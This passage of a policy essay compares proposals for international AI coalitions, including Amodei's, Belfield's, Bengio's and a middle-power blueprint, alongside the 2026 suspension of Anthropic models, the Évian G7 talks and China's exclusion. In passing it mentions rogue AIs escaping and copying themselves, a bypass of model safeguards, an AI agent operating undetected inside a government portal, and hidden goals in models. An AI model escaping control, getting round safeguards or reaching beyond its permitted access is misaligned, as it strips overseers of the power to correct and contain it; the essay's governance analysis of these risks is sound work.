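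Amodei proposes that the United States have independent testers check every model above a certain level of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Coalition members would make their national rules compatible, so that companies could work to similar standards in each country and regulators could learn from one another.

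His case for a lead rests on how much power he expects AI to give a state. He imagines a data centre with the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, 10 million of whom could work on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. He thinks a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. This forecast assumes that a country can quickly turn intelligence into factories and weapons. But if it is even partly right, a government would have strong reasons both to want a lead and to fear a rival's.

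Amodei does not name a leading country, and says members would keep full authority over their own affairs. He hopes the whole world will eventually join to gain the benefits and avoid the growing drawbacks of staying out. But the United States would start with an advantage, because it already runs the export controls he wants other members to copy and has most of the companies whose models they would want to use.

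### One project instead of several companies

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a more centralised arrangement. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper in September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025. He describes four institutions, each of which helps enforce the others:

1. Each country regulates its largest training runs.
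2. An international agency checks that its rules are good enough.
3. Countries that fail the check cannot import the most advanced chips.
4. The United States, its democratic allies and leading companies train frontier models together.

The joint project is mainly a response to cost. Belfield estimated that if the trends of 2024 continued, a frontier training run could by 2030 use tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The data centres would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which only governments and the very richest companies could afford.

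Belfield ranks the joint project against a private one and a purely national one on seven criteria. It comes first for legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. It comes second for security, because a single government can guard its secrets more strictly, and last for feasibility. Adding up the ranks, which he does not do, gives the joint project 10 points and the other two 16 each (lower is better).

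The total makes the result look clearer than it is. Ranks do not show how far apart the options are, and avoiding a race and keeping the peace are closely related, so the total credits the joint project twice for much the same thing. Feasibility matters differently from the other criteria, since a project that never starts does nothing for safety. Belfield does not compare the joint project with a network of separate laboratories like Bengio's, so the joint project's high ranks do not show that one shared project would be better than several.

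In practice, Washington would control the project. The computers would be in the United States, American security services would guard them, and allies would probably have a right to be consulted but no vote. Belfield compares this to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the costs and the United States gets the first and fullest access. He admits that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

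If the project went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to it first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Private laboratories could join it or work on smaller models. The number of frontier projects might fall from about four to one, which would create the single point of failure that Bengio's network was meant to avoid.

Belfield prefers keeping the computers together to spreading them over several countries. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train when its computers were spread out. A single site is also easier to guard and inspect. Spreading out the hardware would not produce independent defenders, since every site would be working on the same model.

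| Proposal | Members | Purpose | Who builds the AI | What they do about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelikow and colleagues | The US and Britain, then selected allies; wider circles for others | Detect and counter AI threats; keep a democratic advantage | Companies working with governments | Government testing, research on countermeasures and emergency options |
| Amodei | Democracies, then any country that meets their standards | Keep democracies ahead; share benefits and safety rules | Competing companies | Mandatory independent tests, power to block release and incident reports |
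| Belfield | The US and its democratic allies | Build frontier models jointly with a clear lead | One American-led partnership | Risk assessments before training and tests before release |
| Bengio's 2023 plan | Several democracies | Defend humanity against rogue AI | Several non-profit laboratories | Research on safety and defensive AI |

None of the American-centred designs explains in much detail how members would find and shut down an AI that had already escaped. Amodei's section on mutual defence, for instance, is about AI that adversaries control. His safety tests might prevent an escape, but a government whose power grid was under attack from an uncontrolled AI would need help finding the AI and shutting it down.

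### What would a lead be for?

Bengio also wants his laboratories to be ahead, but ahead of rogue AIs. The two goals are hard to tell apart in practice, because laboratories that kept their discoveries secret to stay ahead of criminals would also be ahead of China. The important difference is in how governments may use the advantage. Amodei wants the coalition to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, while Bengio's rules would forbid a bid for dominance, even by democracies.

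A lead could improve safety by giving developers time. A project that is six months ahead can spend four of them testing a model and still be ahead when the model is released. Belfield relies on this when he ranks the joint project first for safety. However, those four months might also give an army a large advantage, so somebody would probably argue against spending them on testing. A government that had accepted the need for AI superiority would find that argument hard to reject.

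A national lead also doesn't give the companies that build the models much time. If OpenAI is six months ahead of its Chinese competitors but only two weeks ahead of Anthropic, it still has a reason to hurry. Belfield's single project would remove that pressure, while Zelikow and colleagues want the companies to keep competing. Amodei's tests offer a compromise, since no company could gain by skipping a test that all had to pass. But tests before release would miss models that companies use only internally.

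A large lead may also make rivals more dangerous. Belfield says a country that cannot win the race can accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten drastic action. He thinks including allies would reassure such a country, because an American president would struggle to persuade several governments to plan a surprise attack in secret. The partners could also share evidence about when they were training models and what their tests found.

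But in Belfield's design Washington would hold the computers and make the decisions, so a president might not need to persuade anybody. The allies could object or leave, though perhaps only after the damage was done. Giving them real power would reassure rivals more, but it would also make Washington less likely to agree to the project.

Denying chips to China involves a similar trade-off. It probably slows the development of dangerous models there, but it may also make Chinese officials less willing to share warnings. Many critics doubt that a coalition can control rogue AI without China.

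### Cut off in an evening

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider how they would check their users' nationality.

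Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the public. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after Amazon reported a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company has an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

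The order also cut off people who were trying to protect themselves. About 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries had been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. The order's terms would have let an American hacker keep using the models but not a hospital in Lyon. British users lost access like everyone else, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

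When the government began to relax the order, it let "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 first (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. By then, foreign defenders had lost at least 18 days. If an open-weight model can catch up with the frontier in three months, as DeepSeek claimed of its own model in April, 18 days is a fifth of the time defenders have to prepare.

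The order is nevertheless some of the best evidence for American leadership. The US government cut off customers worldwide from two models in one evening, and no other government could have forced an American company to do that. During a real loss of control, the same power could save lives, although it would not remove a copy that had already escaped. A coalition without the United States would lack that power.

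Zelikow and colleagues foresaw part of the problem in 2024, when they warned that American rules on exporting military technology would obstruct a multinational coalition, and that AI companies depend on foreign staff who need to believe their work makes many countries safer. With the stronger government testing they proposed, officials could have tried the technique themselves, compared the results with those from other models and shown the evidence to allied institutes. Instead, foreign governments had little basis for judging whether the danger justified the order.

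### Lunch at Évian

Five days after the order, the heads of the leading AI companies had lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Évian-les-Bains, France. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led coalition to shape international rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, bases this on two unnamed people who described the closed meeting to CNBC, and adds that the meeting produced no binding commitments.

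According to The Indian Express, Amodei wanted the coalition to arrange access to frontier models, trade chips and components without China, and cooperate against cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks.

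OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, expected the United States to lead the work on standards. He told reporters that the standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). If allies had to accept the standards to keep using American AI, good safety practices could spread quickly, because governments want the models. But allies would also feel pressure to accept a standard that was weak or written to suit American companies.

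The G7 governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that partners would use the models to strengthen their cyberdefences. The summit ended without agreement on the scheme. In their joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

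French President Emmanuel Macron argued that the United States had its own reasons to share. According to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he said nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment. A trusted-partner status would only partly remove that fear, because the United States could revoke it.

Even a small risk of losing access matters. Suppose the best American model is worth 1 to an ally and a weaker model of its own is worth 0.7. If there is a 20% chance that Washington will cut the ally off when it needs help, relying on the American model alone is worth 0.8. Keeping the weaker model as a backup raises this to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.94, so the backup is worth having if it costs less than 0.14. If the chance of a cut-off were 5%, the backup would add 0.035.

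The numbers are invented, but they support Macron's point. An ally can sensibly buy American AI and still spend a lot on an alternative, and Washington could reduce that spending by behaving more predictably. The example probably understates the value of a backup, since a frightened government is most likely to cut off other countries during a crisis, when those countries most need the model.

### Who gains from American leadership?

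Amodei and Hassabis run companies that would benefit from much of what they asked for. Denying chips to China holds back their Chinese competitors, and an agreement on access would have helped Anthropic win back the foreign customers it had just lost. Compatible safety rules would also make it cheaper to sell in many countries.

But Amodei also wants compulsory tests that could block models from his own company, Anthropic. Even while protesting the June order, Anthropic said the government should have the power to stop unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. These requests are more convincing than his case for chip controls, which greatly harm Anthropic's competitors but have little effect on Anthropic.

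Eric Schmidt, one of the four people who wrote the Hoover paper, used to run Google. The paper recommends that governments help keep frontier AI companies financially healthy, which may well be necessary but would also benefit the industry. Amodei thanks two of the other three, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jason Matheny, for comments on his 2026 essay, so the two plans are not entirely independent.

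People who warn against relying on the United States have interests too. At Évian, the heads of Mistral, a French AI company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, both raised the problem of dependence, according to Clubic. Both companies sell alternatives to American models. Macron was speaking for a country with its own AI champion. Belfield works in Britain, which might not be able to afford to build frontier AI alone but would have a role in building it under his project.

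National interests are likely to matter more than any of these. Axios reports that after the lunch, Trump said the United States was "leading China" and "leading the world". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the end of the export controls, he said his department's work with Anthropic would strengthen American leadership. An American government can sincerely want to protect its allies from rogue AI and still put its own advantage first when the two conflict.

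### Could allies depend on Washington safely?

The allies have reason to be cautious about American leadership. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but Belfield notes that they had no say in its decisions and that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. An AI coalition would need firmer terms on decision-making and access from the start.

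Belfield offers two technical ideas that might help, though he did not design either mainly to protect allies. In the first, chips could block a frontier training run until several countries had approved it with cryptographic signatures, which would give each country a veto over training it thought too dangerous. He proposes this for the agreement on chips, but he still expects Washington to decide in the joint project. A veto would also not help an ally that wanted to use a finished model.

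His other idea is to send a copy of the finished model to licensed organisations in each member country. Washington could then no longer cut an ally off by closing its accounts. But thieves would have more places to steal the model from, and if the model turned out to be dangerous, Washington could not shut down every copy. An ally that wanted protection from an American cut-off would have to be able to turn off its own copy quickly and show the others that it had done so.

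The members could also agree on rules for emergencies. For example, the United States could suspend a model immediately, but would have to show its evidence to the other members' safety institutes within a few days or restore access. Organisations protecting hospitals and power grids could keep a restricted version unless the model itself was out of control. Such rules would have let the United States act on 12 June while giving Britain and France a way to challenge the decision. They would work only if the other members' institutes could test frontier models themselves, which is a good reason to extend the Hoover paper's main recommendation to every member.

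The case for American leadership is strongest for stopping and testing American models, because only Washington has the legal power to make their developers cooperate. It is much weaker for deciding which allies may use those models. A coalition could let the United States lead on stopping and testing models without giving it the sole say over access, but Washington would need a reason to give up control it already has.

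The allies have some bargaining power. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry, Britain and Canada have many skilled researchers, and France and Canada have plenty of electricity. They could slow an American project by withholding these. But Belfield doubts they would hold out for long, because the Asian suppliers rely on American military protection against China.

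## Could middle powers do it without Washington or Beijing?

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, talent or customers to matter if they act together. Several proposals would have them start a coalition without either superpower, at least initially. By contrast, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council.

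Bengio has been urging Canada to work with other middle powers on AI. In October 2025 he told a Montreal conference that Canada was "too small by itself to have an influence" (Hemmadi, 2025, *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*). He wanted it to join the European Union and other allies in regulating AI and building safer versions of it, and said it would be a "huge mistake" to conclude that Canada and its allies could no longer catch up. In June 2026 he told a meeting in Ottawa that they could shape a safer path for the whole world.

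A policy adviser at the same meeting was less hopeful, saying "nothing would happen" if Prime Minister Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada did not yet have the leverage. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes the adviser anonymously, under the meeting's rules. By October, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was also calling for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026).

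Middle powers could gain leverage by building AI good enough that they no longer depend on anyone else's, or by refusing to buy AI that fails their safety tests. Bengio wants them to do both, but building is far more expensive.

### A laboratory owned by several countries

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest plan for middle powers to build advanced AI together. Its lead drafter, Charles Martinet, works at Oxford's AI governance initiative, and Bengio is one of its 29 authors. The plan is for "bridge powers", countries with enough researchers, data and computers to contribute to frontier AI but not to sustain it alone. It doesn't list these countries. Most of its examples are European, but it also compares the computing power of the two superpowers with that of the rest of the G7: Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy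 and Japan.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that middle powers face a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese AI lets its supplier copy its data, raise prices or cut it off. A country that avoids foreign AI may fall behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models offer a partial escape, but Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to stop companies from publishing the most dangerous ones. A national champion gives a country more control, but countries that each build their own pay separately for much the same infrastructure.

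In their partnership, researchers would work together at a few core sites, and data centres in other member countries could do some of the training. Members would contribute money, hardware, data or staff in return for rights to use the models. Governments would supervise appointed managers, who could spend money and make technical decisions without every government's agreement. The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

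The partnership would mainly offer reliability. A bank or a hospital may prefer a slightly weaker model if it can control the system and has good reason to trust the answers. Members' companies would get cheap, guaranteed access to the models and build their own applications with them. Since the partnership could not outspend its American competitors, it would also bet on new research methods. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which got fairly close to the frontier while spending less.

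Proponents of a middle-power partnership are optimistic about recruiting because 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. But this figure includes people who left home years ago for well-paid jobs in California, so it measures how many researchers the partnership could try to recruit, not how many it already has.

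The laboratories in Bengio's 2023 network had the single mission of defending humanity against rogue AI, while the blueprint offers its members economic growth, independence, stronger armed forces and more say over global rules. Safety is one of its goals, and also a way to attract researchers who distrust the big companies, but the blueprint doesn't include a plan for detecting or stopping a rogue AI. A new frontier laboratory could also produce one itself. The partnership would have no shareholders to satisfy, so it could wait when a model failed a test, but governments that had spent billions on catching up might not want it to.

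### CERN, Airbus or Gaia-X?

Supporters often compare such a project to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN shows that governments can share the cost of equipment none of them would buy alone, and the blueprint adopts its principle that members pay in proportion. But CERN publishes its results, whereas Abecassis and colleagues expect frontier AI to depend on trade secrets. CERN also has no commercial rivals, while an AI project would compete with companies that release better models every few months.

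Airbus, the European aircraft maker, is a closer match because it had to sell a product. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, attributes Airbus's success to having a company with its own balance sheet, clear responsibility for delivering aircraft, and customers who placed binding orders. By contrast, Gaia-X, Europe's attempt at a shared cloud and data system, had a standards association, little capital, and no product that any single party was responsible for. After years of work, it had not produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

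Brookings therefore proposes that governments commit to buying the coalition's products before they exist. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction. One per cent of that is €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the EU's largest AI data centres. International trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, but include exceptions for security.

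### How far would the money go?

The blueprint contains no total budget, only an estimate that the infrastructure would cost "tens of billions". Abecassis and colleagues do project the cost of a leading training run, which they put at $480 million in 2025 and multiply by 2.4 each year, and of a leading computing cluster, which they put at $3 billion and multiply by 1.9. For 2028 this gives:

Training run: $0.48 billion × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

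Computing cluster: $3 billion × 1.9³ ≈ $20.6 billion

The training figure already includes a share of the hardware, so adding the two would count some of the cost twice. The figure leaves out salaries, and a frontier laboratory may do several large runs a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the estimates are unreliable and cite others that are several times higher.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Leading cluster in 2028, as the blueprint projects it | $20.6 billion |
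| EU tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", public and private money | €30 billion (about $35 billion) |
| Middle-power programme for industrial AI, as Brookings estimates it | Several hundred billion dollars over several years |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in 2026 | More than $700 billion |

The EU tender is worth about 5% of what the five American companies expect to spend in 2026. Not all of that spending is on AI, and it covers serving many customers as well as training new models. The partnership would need to match only one leading developer. On the blueprint's figures, $35 billion would more than cover the cost of the leading cluster of 2028.

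But the EU plans to divide the money among as many as seven sites, leaving about $5 billion for each, which is less than the blueprint's projected cost for the leading cluster in 2026. Brookings says that member states still compete over which country will host the computers and whose company will lead. The first sites should open around mid-2028, whereas the blueprint was based on having five by 2027. If the cost of a leading cluster nearly doubles each year, building one a year later would take nearly twice as much money.

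The gap in existing hardware is also large. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the rest of the G7 had 79,000, according to figures in the blueprint from the research group Epoch AI. Five gigafactories with 100,000 chips each would add half a million chips. If, for illustration, each new chip did the work of three H100s and American computing power doubled every year, the new sites would have about 17% as much computing power as the United States by October 2028. That could be enough to train a good model if Europe pooled the chips, but it would leave much less for experiments and for running defensive AI all day.

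A partnership might therefore get near the frontier, but governments should not count on its models being as capable as a rogue AI from a leading company. Brookings points out that Chinese open-weight models, which cost very little to use, weaken the case for paying to build another general-purpose model. Rather than try to match American models, it would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where buyers care who controls the system. An attacker would also want to get into these systems, so controlling them may do more for defence than having a model slightly behind the best.

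### American permission would still matter

A laboratory set up without the United States would still run on American chips. Noetra, a Japanese consortium building AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and the blueprint assumes that members can keep buying such hardware. Brookings expects that the United States might attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts or use its security alliances to discourage countries from joining.

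It cites a draft State Department letter that would tell countries in Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative, that they could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. Reuters reported on the draft in August 2026. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power coalition. The State Department declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it would send the letter.

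The United States also depends on its allies, because American companies need their chip supplies. Belfield suggests that if Washington shut its allies out, they could withhold resources from the United States and put them into a joint project of their own. That might make the project competitive, but it would also slow the United States relative to China. Brookings advises against using supplies as a threat, because doing so would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models as a backup would take longer to give them leverage but would be much less provocative.

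### Making safety the price of entry

Middle powers have no frontier developers to regulate, but they can still influence how companies deploy models and what those companies must prove about them, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Market access is the obvious way to use that influence. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety requirements. Their article, which PYMNTS summarises in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), calls for tests before deployment, independent audits, shared testing facilities and a common system for reporting incidents.

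Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, explain why companies might not do enough testing on their own. AI agents are becoming cheaper to run, but checking their work still takes scarce human experts. A company that skips the checks keeps the savings, while other people bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Similarly, a country that insists on careful checks may fall behind one that does not. Catalini and colleagues want democracies to block uncertified AI services at a "digital border", so that companies have to prove their systems are safe before they can profit from them.

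For this to work, a regulator has to know that a company is running the same model that passed the test. Catalini and colleagues suggest using logs that nobody can alter, along with cryptographic receipts, which are digital signatures showing which version of a model did a piece of work. A receipt can prove that the company did not swap the model, but it can't prove that the test was good enough.

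The rules could spread beyond the coalition. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect: a global company follows the strictest rules it faces, then lobbies other governments to adopt them so that its competitors have to follow them too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a company's spending on compliance becomes a barrier to new competitors. A coalition could reduce that barrier by paying for small companies' tests. Otherwise, its rules might strengthen the few large developers it wants to control.

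Companies are most likely to follow one set of rules everywhere when running separate versions would cost more. Anthropic switched its models off for everybody in June 2026 because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Blocking users by the country they are in is easier, so a company could probably offer a tested model in Paris and an untested one in Texas. European testing would still have some value for users in Texas, because any fault the auditors find would also be in other copies of the same model.

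*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises people who treat the spread of European rules as evidence that the rules are right. A company may follow them only because it wants European customers. A coalition should therefore judge its audits by whether they find dangerous faults, not by how many companies undergo them.

Bengio also wants private auditors or insurers to assess AI companies, because he doubts regulators have the expertise. An insurer that must pay for damage has good reason to look for problems beforehand. But Catalini and colleagues think private insurers may be unable to cover the largest risks from near-AGI systems, and cannot set sensible prices until companies report incidents in a standard way. Insurance may work reasonably well for an agent that breaks into one company, but an insurer can't keep a promise to pay for a worldwide disaster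 if paying would bankrupt it.

### When would a developer leave?

A developer has reason to stay as long as its profit from the coalition's customers exceeds the cost of the rules, including any business it loses elsewhere because the rules slow it down. Suppose two developers each make $10 billion a year from members' markets, and testing the products they sell there costs each $1 billion. Leaving would save each developer $1 billion but lose it $10 billion, so both stay.

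However, rules on products would miss models that companies use only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. To reach such models, a coalition could refuse to buy anything from a developer unless auditors could examine every powerful model it trained. That might slow its research. Suppose that a developer who leaves can then take $12 billion of business outside the coalition from one who stays, while the one who stays picks up $6 billion of the other's customers inside it. Compared with both leaving, each developer's annual gain would be:

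| | If its rival stays | If its rival leaves |
|---|---|---|
| It stays | 10 − 1 = $9 billion | 16 − 1 − 12 = $3 billion |
| It leaves | $12 billion | $0 |

If both stay, either could do better by leaving, because $12 billion is more than $9 billion. Once one has left, the other does better by staying. The coalition would end up with one careful supplier and one faster developer that no member could inspect. If members' markets were worth more than $13 billion to each developer, both would stay. Adding a large country such as India might therefore determine whether the stricter rule works at all.

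Some developers would not care about losing access to the coalition's market, however large it could realistically become. A company that publishes its weights for free may earn little there, and a border check cannot stop criminals from downloading the model. A military laboratory has no foreign customers to lose. A company that expected to build superintelligence next year might also be willing to give up a year of sales in Europe to get there first.

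Washington could interfere with a developer that wanted to stay. Hemmadi reports that the Trump administration had warned other countries against regulating American technology companies, and that France, Germany and others had tried to weaken the EU's own AI law. But an advocate at the Ottawa meeting said that worried employees at several American developers did not trust the American government to act in good faith, and so wanted middle powers to do more. These employees may not be typical, but their support could make it harder for a company to walk away from a reasonable safety test.

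The coalition's members would also suffer if a developer left. Hospitals and businesses would lose a model they relied on, and their complaints could break up the coalition before the lost sales hurt the developer. A shared laboratory would help even if it lagged behind the developer, because members could use its model instead. That would make the coalition's threat to close its market much more credible.

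### Threatening to stop other people's AI

Some strategists would rely on force instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that any state seeking a monopoly on power through AI should expect its rivals to retaliate by disabling its AI projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A later proposal applies the idea to Europe. France, Britain and other willing states would found a coalition, open to every country, that aims to eventually put most advanced AI chips under joint supervision. They would warn in advance that they might act against anyone who developed AI beyond certain thresholds outside the coalition. They would start with measures such as trade restrictions, then escalate to cyberattacks and sabotage, and finally to missile strikes on data centres as a last resort.

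Such a threat could influence a developer that did not need European customers, including one that kept its most powerful models to itself. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better security may make covert sabotage impossible, leaving missiles as the only option and risking nuclear escalation. Vague thresholds would give European leaders room to hold back, but a developer could more easily cross one by mistake. The Europeans would also have to judge secret research from outside, which could be difficult given that Australia's government did not notice an OpenAI agent in its own Medicare portal.

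Forethought, a research group, discusses a related way to enforce a deal in which allies supply chips and the United States gives them access to frontier AI. If Washington broke the deal, the allies could use kill switches to destroy American data centres. Forethought places this late in the process, after the world has understood what AGI means for security. It is hard to see why an American president would agree to such an arrangement.

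A missile strike would also do little against a rogue AI that had already copied itself elsewhere, and it might start a war just when the countries involved needed to cooperate. Trade restrictions are the only part of this plan that a coalition could use without risking war, and they do not require anyone to threaten the other measures.

### Useful work from behind the frontier

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges AI safety advocates to help middle powers pursue their national interests instead of global governance. According to the study of twenty jurisdictions, he thinks their attempts to constrain frontier developers through domestic regulation were always marginal and are now counterproductive. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* likewise recommends that countries such as Britain and Canada put AI to practical use rather than try to build AGI.

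Leicht is probably right that one middle power's rules will not change how OpenAI trains its models. His objection is weaker against a large group of buyers. Using more AI may give such a group more bargaining power, because a country that spends more on AI is a more valuable customer. But the countries would have to agree on their conditions before they became too dependent to refuse a bad product.

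A coalition could do useful work on evaluation without a frontier model of its own. Its members could pool their testers, buy enough computing power for realistic simulations and check the companies' claims. They would have particular reason to do this in 2026, because the White House intended to keep its framework for reviewing frontier models secret. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the framework is supposed to give American officials access to models up to thirty days before release. Allied governments that could not see the criteria would need their own tests to know what an American approval meant.

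Those testers would need access to the newest models, since older ones may not show the same problems. OpenAI's earlier models had encountered the hole in its sandbox and given up, so a laboratory with only those models might have concluded the sandbox was safe. The coalition could make early access for its testers one condition of selling in its market. This seems more realistic than demanding a veto over training, because developers already let Britain's institute test some of their models before launch.

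Safety research can also begin on smaller models. Scientists can look for hidden goals in an open-weight model or try several designs for a guardrail, then ask a frontier developer to repeat the most promising experiments. Sometimes a method would stop working on a larger model, and it is better to learn that before anyone relies on it.

Standards would cost even less. Catalini and colleagues recommend public libraries of rare failures, common formats for audits, and paid teams of outsiders who attack widely used models and publish what they find. Companies have little reason to share records of failures with competitors, so several may make the same mistake. If the coalition wrote a single form for reporting incidents, a hospital in Seoul could learn from a failure in Toronto without waiting for the developer to disclose it.

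A small country can also bring together people whose governments are rivals. Singapore did this in May 2026 with a meeting on AI safety research, which led to *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Its steering committee included Bengio, Stuart Russell and several scientists from Chinese institutions. Chatham House classifies neither Singapore nor the United Arab Emirates as a democracy, yet both joined Canada and Australia in the September 2026 call for controls on frontier models. A coalition that admitted only democracies would have to find some other way to work with them.

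## Does leaving out China defeat the purpose?

Chinese institutions produced 35 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. A coalition of democracies would deliberately exclude these institutions, although a rogue AI could start in any of them. Critics add that China will not accept inspections or rules from a group that excludes it, and that a coalition trying to stay ahead of China will speed up the race it fears. If the critics are right on every point, the coalition would leave much of the danger unregulated and increase the rest.

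### Danger from outside

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) criticises the international half of Amodei's plan. He points out that neither an AI-designed biological weapon nor an uncontrolled AI would stop at the coalition's borders, and that such failures could also destabilise fragile states and fuel wars. He concludes that the rules must apply everywhere the risk does, as much to be effective as to be fair.

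How much a coalition would miss depends on who joins. A coalition of every country except China would cover about two-thirds of the notable models of 2025, while one made up only of middle powers would cover at most 13 of the 107, or 12%. These shares don't measure risk, since one careless laboratory may be enough to cause a disaster. But most of the incidents of summer 2026 began with American companies, so a coalition that included the United States could have dealt with them without China's help. Ryan's point shows that a coalition of democracies cannot be enough, but one could still be useful, just as a country gains something by making its own nuclear reactors safe even if its neighbour does not.

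### Why would an outsider let inspectors in?

Ryan thinks any serious system needs verification and legitimacy. A closed group will struggle with both, because inspectors have to see the places where dangerous work happens, including those in countries unfriendly to the coalition, and the people who must follow the rules need some part in writing them.

China's government objects to closed groups. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. When a reporter asked about it the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines in this field or form "closed, exclusive small circles" (translated from 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子*, 2026). In August another spokesperson had opposed "camp-based confrontation", according to Xinhua's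 *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). *China says nations free to choose AI models* (Sajid, 2026) quotes him as urging respect for every country's "digital sovereignty".

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) argues at greater length for a system centred on the United Nations. It argues that export controls have not stopped AI from spreading and make countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. The contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, which have an obvious interest in ending export controls, but a Cambridge researcher co-led the work.

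These statements show that Beijing dislikes being left out, but not whether it would let foreign inspectors into Alibaba's data centres if it were included. Washington might refuse inspectors too. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). So anyone who rejects the coalition because it excludes China is comparing it with an agreement that neither superpower has shown it would accept.

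Legitimacy matters more for some rules than for others. A Chinese company may accept European safety tests that it considers unfair in order to reach European customers. But the coalition would need the Chinese government's cooperation for any rule that required that government to open its own buildings to inspectors or admit its own failures.

### Arms race or suicide race?

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, attacks Amodei's idea of an "entente" of democracies. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, which both sides lose if either finishes, because whoever builds the AI cannot control it. He considers the race to AGI a suicide race because he thinks people are closer to building AGI than to learning how to control it. If the West hurries, he expects that China will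 too, and that both will cut corners on safety.

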